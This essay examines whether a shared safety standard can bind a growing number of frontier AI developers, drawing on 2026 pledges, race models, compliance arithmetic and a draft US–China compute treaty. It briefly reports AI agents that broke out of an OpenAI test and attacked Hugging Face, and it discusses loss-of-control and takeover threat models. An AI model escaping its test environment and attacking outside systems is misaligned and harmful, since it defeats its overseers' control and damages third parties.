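# Whether a shared safety standard can bind a growing number of frontier AI developers

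## What it means for one safety standard to bind every frontier developer

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train them at great expense, and other organisations in the United States, China and elsewhere are behind them by varying amounts. The models bring both benefits and risks. Someone might use one to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or a model might act against its developers' intentions. People disagree about whether one set of safety rules can hold for every organisation able to build such models, however many there eventually are.

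By late 2026 leading developers had said they wanted common limits, and many of their own staff had said that no company would slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July, expressed this most fully. An early version carried 1,171 names, and a week later a US congressman's endorsement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), put the figure above 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and society might need more time. But they wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive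 pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signers he knew wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's support. The statement they signed did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Other experts in the article added that the companies wanted someone neutral to check that a slowdown was real and to hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

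Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented beneath the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That fairly described the mood in July, though individual companies have since made some sacrifices. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. The heads of several companies then called for a slower pace in September.

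### Who counts, and what counts as bound

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. This definition depends on how a developer's models compare with others. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for governing such companies, instead defines a frontier model by its potential danger, as a highly capable general model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon.

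Over time, the two definitions cover different sets of developers. A developer two years behind the leaders is not at the frontier, but it may be able to build what the leaders had two years ago, and if that was dangerous then, it may well still be dangerous. A universal standard, one intended to cover every developer in any country that is able to cause the harm, therefore has to reach more and more organisations even if the number of leaders never changes. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with a measurable cutoff called a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. They also warned that computation alone is an imperfect guide, because better data and new algorithms can produce leading performance.

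A safety standard is a stated requirement on how developers build, test, secure or release a technology. Binding a developer means making it comply even when it would gain by not complying. Saying that an industry "has" a standard causes much confusion because people use the phrase for four different situations.

Saying that one safety standard binds every frontier developer sometimes means only that somebody has written the standard down, which doesn't commit anyone to following it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote one in 2023. Under it, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, base the release decision on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

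In one sense, a standard binds the developers that have signed it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (also SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that lists "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a signer that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

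Binding may also mean that developers actually obey the standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that the work had begun. However, Anthropic chose this rule for itself, so its conduct is weak evidence of what a company does under a rule it dislikes.

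A standard binds developers only if they comply even when they would rather not. In the summer of 2026, the US government constrained two developers without much of a standard. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan described the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency.

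Legislation is the usual way to attach a penalty to a written requirement, but a law applies only within its jurisdiction. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) in September, but no such law can apply universally. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but thought this might change once Democrats took control of Congress in January.

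### Standards, bans, pauses and non-proliferation rules

A safety standard lets anyone build a technology if they meet certain conditions, such as testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A ban forbids a technology however carefully someone makes it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, prohibits member states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. A pause stops work for a time, as in the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. A non-proliferation rule limits who may have the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons and required the other members to have none.

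Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, falls between a standard and a pause. In his September essay, Amodei said that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The language has shifted, even within one company. In June, Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or temporarily pause; in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are compatible, since one can want an option without wanting to use it, but treating them as the same would misrepresent Anthropic's position. Of the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November, three (risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) are safety standards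 as the term is used here, and the other two are limits on speed.

These differences matter for the history because a ban makes the builder give up the whole value of the technology, whereas a standard makes it pay for precautions and accept some delay. Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and biotechnology have each had a different mixture of such rules. Even if states evaded a weapons ban, companies might still comply with a testing requirement, and their compliance would not show that a ban would have held.

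### When a developer keeps a rule

The compliance condition puts this in terms of costs. A developer keeps a rule when the cost of keeping it is less than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught:

cost of keeping the rule < chance of detection × loss if caught

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses 40 by following the rule and 60 if caught breaking it. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss from cheating is 30, which is less than 40, so the developer breaks the rule. At 80%, the expected loss is 48, so the developer follows it. The two losses are equal when the chance of detection is 40 divided by 60, or about 67%.

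The number of developers can affect this condition only by changing one of its three quantities, so anyone who argues that having more developers prevents a standard from binding them all has to say which quantity changes.

| Situation | Cost of keeping the rule | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 80% | 60 | 48 | Developer complies |
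| More rivals raise the cost | 50 | 80% | 60 | 48 | Developer cheats |
| Inspectors spread thinner | 40 | 50% | 60 | 30 | Developer cheats |
| Penalty shrinks | 40 | 80% | 45 | 36 | Developer cheats |

A company that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to rivals that skip the tests, and the more rivals it has close behind, the more it stands to lose.

The chance of detecting a breach depends on the share of developers that inspectors can check. An inspectorate that can carry out eight thorough inspections a year can cover 80% of ten developers but only half of sixteen. Detection need not fall as the industry grows, though, because the inspectorate can hire more inspectors, and a larger industry has more rivals and disgruntled employees who might report breaches.

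A fine fixed in law is the same whether there are ten developers or a hundred, but a boycott by other companies weakens as the offender finds more partners. If no authority that wants to punish a developer can reach it, the developer loses almost nothing by breaking the rule, and no amount of inspection will make the rule bind.

Keeping a safety rule may also benefit a developer. Amodei argued in November that recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices, and that rivals who hear this become interested in the same practices. If so, keeping a rule helps a developer recruit, which offsets some of the burden, and a rule whose benefits to the developer outweigh its burdens needs no enforcement. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, though he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

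Companies also face legal trouble if they try to impose the penalty themselves. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs object to a private pact. They do not object to a company slowing down by its own decision, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen this problem and wanted the government to mediate, or at least enable, such talks between companies.

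### Defection, weak links, chokepoints and verification

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone risks losing. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting, which means breaking or leaving a shared rule while others keep it, even when it is certain that the others will comply. In a milder situation, called an assurance game, each party would willingly comply if it could be sure the others would too. Axios' description fits both. Reliable information about one another may be enough for developers in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty for defecting.

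A weakest-link risk is one whose size depends on the least careful actor, whatever the others do. If one developer releases an open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the safeguards on every other company's models do little good, since anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters. Not all AI risks are weakest-link risks. One danger Amodei described in September was a swarm of AI agents more capable than those that had broken out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. At first, only the strongest developers could produce such a swarm. He has also argued that well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If so, careful leading developers can partly offset the risk created by less careful ones.

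A chokepoint is an input that every builder needs and few suppliers control, such as enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon or advanced chips for a frontier model. Whoever controls it can refuse to supply it or set conditions on its supply. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for refusal in September when she urged the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, Berkowitz reported.

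Verification is how outsiders check that developers are following a rule. One method is Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators can see a great deal, but only where a company or government lets them in. Satellite photographs of a data centre require no permission but reveal far less about what happens inside.

### Three positions

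Some people hold that once many organisations can build frontier AI, no safety requirement can bind them all. They argue that competition puts developers who comply at a greater disadvantage, that inspectors lose track of who is building what, and that eventually someone builds beyond the reach of regulators. They point to nuclear weapons, nuclear power and biotechnology, where development continued despite known dangers.

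Others think the number of developers matters much less than what they depend on. If all of them need the same scarce chips, a few governments can enforce a standard on a large industry by controlling the chip supply.

A third view is that a standard is worth having even if it doesn't cover everyone, because rules that bind the leading developers would delay the newest dangers and give everyone else time to prepare. Amodei's September plan leans toward this view. It starts with one company, moves to the democratic countries, and seeks agreement with authoritarian governments only as far as possible. That last step looks distant. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic".

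All sides use the nuclear comparison. Gao likened an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes good enough at creating better AI for progress to feed on itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, while some experts in Nolan's report saw nuclear arms control as a model for a deal that the parties could verify. The three positions differ mostly on matters of fact. The pessimists are right only if additional builders weakened restraint in the past and outsiders could not detect a breach by an AI developer in time. Relying on chokepoints works only if the supply of chips stays concentrated and governments are willing to use that concentration against their own companies as well as foreign ones. The case for binding only the leaders depends almost entirely on how much of the danger is a weakest-link risk and whether the time gained is long enough to build defences before the laggards catch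 up.

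## The case that more developers make a universal standard unenforceable

The pessimists' argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. More and more organisations become able to build AI that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Each of them can gain by spending less on safety than its rivals.
3. Each new developer is harder for outsiders to watch.
4. One careless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe.
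5. Therefore, a safety requirement meant for all of them will eventually fail.

More organisations will almost certainly reach any given level of capability, because chips get cheaper, researchers publish their methods, and followers copy what worked for the leaders. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, has written about how technologies spread. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he suggests asking how fast a technology's price and complexity are falling. Transistors have become far cheaper, for example, while fighter jets have not.

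Companies could also plausibly gain from cutting safety, since stopping to test can lose them customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the potential harms from AI also fall on other people, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. The pressure to cut corners may be greatest on developers that are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. The researchers varied the level of risk, but, as the title indicates, falling behind drove players to the unsafe option. But in a mathematical model of competing states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a state that is behind avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up, provided it is not very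 capable or is only moderately hostile to the leader.

Newcomers are harder to watch because they tend to be smaller and less well known, and some are abroad. Suleyman thought a comprehensive framework would have to cover everyone from technology giants and militaries to startups and small university research groups.

A single careless developer can defeat a shared standard only if the danger is a weakest-link risk, where one developer's failure is enough to cause the harm. If the danger instead grows with the number of developers who cheat, a standard can do a lot of good despite some cheating, just as speed limits save lives even though drivers break them every day.

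Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. In the compliance condition, competition raises the cost of keeping the rule and poor visibility lowers the chance of detection, but neither changes what a developer loses if caught. If competition raised the cost to 50 and the chance of detection fell to 50%, a penalty above 100 would still make the developer comply. The pessimists therefore also need to show that nobody could impose such a penalty on every developer.

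### The historical premise

Pessimists also appeal to history. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, writes that a technology's "makers quickly lose control over the path their inventions take". He compares the atomic bomb's designers, who could not prevent a nuclear war, to Henry Ford, who could not prevent car accidents.

Many of his examples involve dangers that the inventors did not foresee. Refrigerator manufacturers, for example, did not know that their coolants would damage the ozone layer. Such cases show that inventors are bad at predicting consequences, but not that people build things they know to be dangerous.

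The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a better example. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the project's haste partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

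Pessimists can also point out that several more states built nuclear arsenals, that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against it, that Chernobyl's operators ran a reactor with faults known to some of its designers, and that a Chinese scientist edited human embryos despite his field's objections. Somebody went ahead in each case, but that alone does not show that the number of builders was the reason. The Manhattan Project had only one feared rival, and that rival was not close to succeeding. Its physicists refused to stop, but they kept something like a safety requirement by checking the calculations on whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they tested it.

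### The arithmetic of universal compliance

The simplest argument that numbers matter uses multiplication. Suppose that each developer complies with a rule with probability 0.95, and that no developer's decision depends on anyone else's. The chance that all *n* developers comply is then 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all comply) = 0.95ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 77% for five developers, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. For 20 developers to have a 95% chance of all complying, each would need about a 99.7% chance of complying.

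Time has the same effect. If five developers each decide afresh every year whether to comply, they make 50 decisions in a decade, and the chance that none of them breaks the rule is again 8%. On these assumptions, keeping the industry small would only delay the first breach.

The assumption that the decisions are independent is a strong one. Developers often comply for the same reason, such as fear of a particular regulator or dependence on a particular supplier. In the most extreme case, everyone complies when a regulator works, which is 95% of the time, and nobody complies when it fails. Each developer still complies 95% of the time, but so does the whole group, whether it has five members or 50.

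A more realistic case lies between the two. Suppose the regulator works 90% of the time. When it works, each developer complies with probability 99.5%, and when it fails, each complies with probability 54.5%. Each developer's average probability of complying is again 95%.

| Number of developers | All comply if decisions are independent | All comply if a regulator strongly influences them | All comply if a regulator determines every decision |
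|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 81% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 70% | 95% |

A shared cause does not reduce the average number of breaches. With 50 developers the average is 2.5 in every column, but in the last column all 50 break the rule together one time in twenty, and none break it otherwise. That is much better if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the harm instead grows with the number of developers who break the rule, the average harm may be no lower, and a rare collapse of the whole system could be worse than frequent breaches by a few developers.

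Some developers may also be out of the regulator's reach. Suppose a regulator determines the behaviour of 45 developers, so that they either all comply or all fail to, and five others decide independently. If the group of 45 complies with probability 0.95, and so does each of the five, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95 × 0.77, or about 74%. Adding another 45 developers under the same regulator would not change this figure, but adding five more outside its reach would reduce it to about 57%. The pessimists' case is therefore strongest if no common authority or supplier can influence most of the new developers.

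### A race with more teams

Multiplying the developers' probabilities of complying treats each probability as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents the best-known model of an AI race, explains how rivals might lower these probabilities. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

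The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with zero enmity therefore doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

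Teams' capabilities vary randomly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and cutting corners on safety helps little, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

The easiest version to solve is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which has an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the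 cost:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. An enmity of 0.5 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

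| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

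The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Two teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that is clearly ahead has room to be careful.

The danger from publishing capabilities depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins, and found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead makes victory very likely. An earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a direct qualification of the 2013 result. In less decisive races, openness makes everyone safer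 on balance. The information in these models is about a rival's capabilities, but an inspector could report that a developer had followed its safety rules without revealing how close it was to winning.

The race model's main limitation for assessing a universal standard is that it has no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues explain why teams would cut safety without one. They did not test whether a penalty could stop them, though they suggested that teams could reduce the danger by merging, building trust or agreeing to leave the equilibrium together. The model also assumes that a careless team that loses does no harm, so it isn't a weakest-link model. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect safety too, they found that the race became more dangerous as the loser's effect grew relative to the winner's.

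### More recent models of AI companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every company. In Gan's main version, each of *n* companies counts only one *n*th of the extra danger its own speed creates. An additional company therefore weakens the incentive for caution, because every company then counts a smaller share of the danger it causes and has one more rival to take the prize from.

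Gan estimated that two racing companies would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three companies, the figures were 50% and 75%, and with four or five they were 95% and 81%. The absolute numbers mean little, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and adjusted the strength of the competition until three companies spent half their computing power on research. The pattern is more interesting, because most of the increase comes from the third company and none comes from the fifth, since four companies already race as fast as the model allows. If this is roughly right, the damage from competition occurs while the industry is still small, and stopping the twentieth developer would be too late to prevent it.

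In another version of the model, each company adds its own fixed amount of danger. Individual companies may then slow down as the industry grows, but total risk still increased in all of Gan's cases, which covered up to five companies.

In Gan's model, a common rule on research spending cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% for three companies. In the main version, such a rule has the same effect for any number of companies, as long as it binds them all. But a voluntary pledge would not last, since each company would gain by speeding up again. Gan also expects the White House accord of September 2026 not to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. The model therefore supports the pessimists' account of competition, but it also shows how much an enforceable rule could reduce the risk.

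Danger might also restrain companies without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If AI gets too far ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would end both companies' profits. When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable. When the danger is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

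This seriously challenges the premise that every developer gains by cutting safety, but the model has only two companies, and its equilibrium depends on each one seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress for a while, since it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A growing industry would make restraint even harder to sustain if newcomers were harder to observe, so the pessimists' concern about visibility matters more here than the number of companies.

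### The unilateralist's curse

All these models assume that developers are competing for something, but more developers could cause trouble even if none of them were selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take an action on behalf of the group. Each person honestly estimates the action's value. If the action is actually harmful, it will still go ahead if just one person overestimates its value.

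Suppose that the true value is −1, and each estimate includes an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the action is beneficial. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

This comes to about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 97% for 20. It rises even if nobody is biased or careless, because the most optimistic estimate in a larger group is more likely to be far too high, just as the winner of an auction with many bidders tends to have overestimated the item's value.

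Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was preventing public scrutiny of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the staff were right. Similarly, one AI developer might publish a dangerous model because it sincerely believes the benefits to humanity outweigh the risks.

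The unilateralist's curse differs from a race in its cause and its remedies. A developer in a race cuts back on safety because it fears a rival will win, and it might stop if a penalty made recklessness unprofitable or if it trusted its rivals more. A unilateralist acts because it disagrees about what is good, so reassurance about its rivals would not change its mind. A large enough penalty might still deter it, but Bostrom and colleagues mostly suggest ways of deciding together, such as sharing evidence, holding a majority vote or deferring to an existing law. They cite American microbiologists' 1974 agreement to pause recombinant DNA research as an example of scientists deferring to a collective decision.

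They also note that careful people can protect themselves against the curse by demanding a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one of their examples, the right threshold rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people often mistake the curse for a flaw that affects every kind of agent. It is unclear whether AI developers are modest enough to raise their thresholds this way. The formula, like the arithmetic of compliance, also assumes independent errors. If developers read the same evidence and make similar mistakes, adding more developers has less effect.

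The curse applies to blocking an action as well as taking one. If a treaty needs every party's agreement, a single overly pessimistic government can stop it. Involving more developers and countries could therefore make a universal standard harder to adopt, even before anyone has a reason to break it.

### What the argument's supporters conclude

*The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, proposes ten steps towards containment, which it defines as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down technologies. Suleyman is often associated with the view that nobody can control AI, and the book's first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible", but the chapter before the ten steps is called "Containment Must Be Possible".

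He calls regulation essential but objects to relying on it alone. He says that it cannot stop accidents or determined criminals, and that governments want to lead in AI as well as control it. He also identifies conditions that make a technology easier to contain. Governments could ban the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed, and the concentrated supply of chip-making materials, machines and knowledge helps to contain AI in the near term. He therefore argues that containment is very difficult and requires much more than laws, not that a large number of developers makes it impossible.

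In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He proposed capping the computing power anyone could use for training and lowering the cap over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. Under his proposal, countries would track chip sales and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. He and Nate Soares again called for an international treaty in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

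Yudkowsky holds an unusually strong version of the premise that one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. He believes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe, so a careful developer would cause the same catastrophe as a careless one. On his view, a universal safety standard would not help even if everyone obeyed it. He sees the spread of capability as a reason to act while dangerous training still requires large data centres that governments can find. His proposal makes sense only if governments can enforce a rule on every developer, so he disagrees with the pessimists about enforcement, though he shares their fear of proliferation.

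Critics of the 2026 slowdown proposals draw the opposite conclusion, that American developers should keep going because rivals, above all in China, would not stop. President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him that "whoever wins AI, wins". In his view, a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would threaten both, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. He writes that China already leads in such models and that users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

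Fear of falling behind a rival can also make governments accept more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was losing the race.

Some people who doubt that a slowdown would work still don't want the race to continue. John Strand, the owner of a security company, told TechRadar that the situation felt like the start of an atomic arms race. He expected restrictions by individual companies or countries to be very hard to maintain until the United States, China and the main AI companies were all negotiating together. But he pointed out that the nuclear powers eventually started discussing limits. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War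 arms treaties.

The evidence that China would refuse any limit is weaker than these critics suggest. Beijing accused the campaigners of fearmongering, but Amodei's essay had also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so Beijing's reaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rule that bound both countries equally. Suleyman wrote in 2023 that China was regulating civilian AI more strictly than the West, though Western defence officials told him that national security uses faced no meaningful barriers.

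The objection is also strongest against a long slowdown. If a standard delayed each American model by two weeks for testing, a rival several months behind would still be behind, but a slowdown of a year or two could eliminate the lead. The objection depends on there being only one determined rival with enough chips and talent, so it would apply equally if the world had just two frontier developers, one in each country. An agreement between the two governments would remove most of the objection even if there were 50 developers.

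## The case that governments can enforce a standard through what all developers need

Two governments could bind 50 developers to a safety standard if all 50 depended on the same few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Governments with authority over these suppliers could let them sell chips only to developers that follow the standard. On this view, enforcement depends much more on how many states and suppliers have to agree than on how many AI companies there are.

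In the compliance condition, a chokepoint mainly increases what a developer loses if caught violating the standard. A fine may be small relative to a company's profits, but a developer that can't get chips can't train competitive models and may lose its whole business.

Universal compliance is also more likely with fewer decision-makers. If three governments each have a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all three do is 86%, compared with 8% for 50 independent developers. But governments can change their minds, and if two governments each have a 95% chance of complying in any given year, the chance that both comply for a decade is only 36%.

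Cutting off an outsider is also easier than binding the countries that lead in AI. A single indispensable supplier can refuse to sell to a small country, but a rule for American and Chinese developers needs the consent of both governments.

### A draft agreement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such an agreement in full. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft is mostly a ban, because they share Yudkowsky's view that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. But governments could use many of the same mechanisms to enforce a safety standard.

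The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, in which either could veto any decision. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, monitor data centres and update the limits on training. These limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses:

| Operations used | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report the code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
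| More than 10²⁴ | Not train the model, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| More than 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Not carry out the training |

The upper limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation and leave a margin for error.

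Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that inspectors could visit. Owners of small clusters might have to move them, but could keep using them remotely. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily, but would take far longer to train a banned model.

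Members would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The technical body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders, which gives countries a reason to join. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies also attract members by supporting peaceful uses of the technologies they police.

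Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Chips exchange data much faster when training a model than when running a finished one, so one option is to connect them with cables too slow for training. Inspectors could also measure power use or rerun some of the work an operator had declared. If they still couldn't tell whether the operator was breaking the rules, the operator would have to switch off the chips.

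Chip controls alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then do so without telling anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

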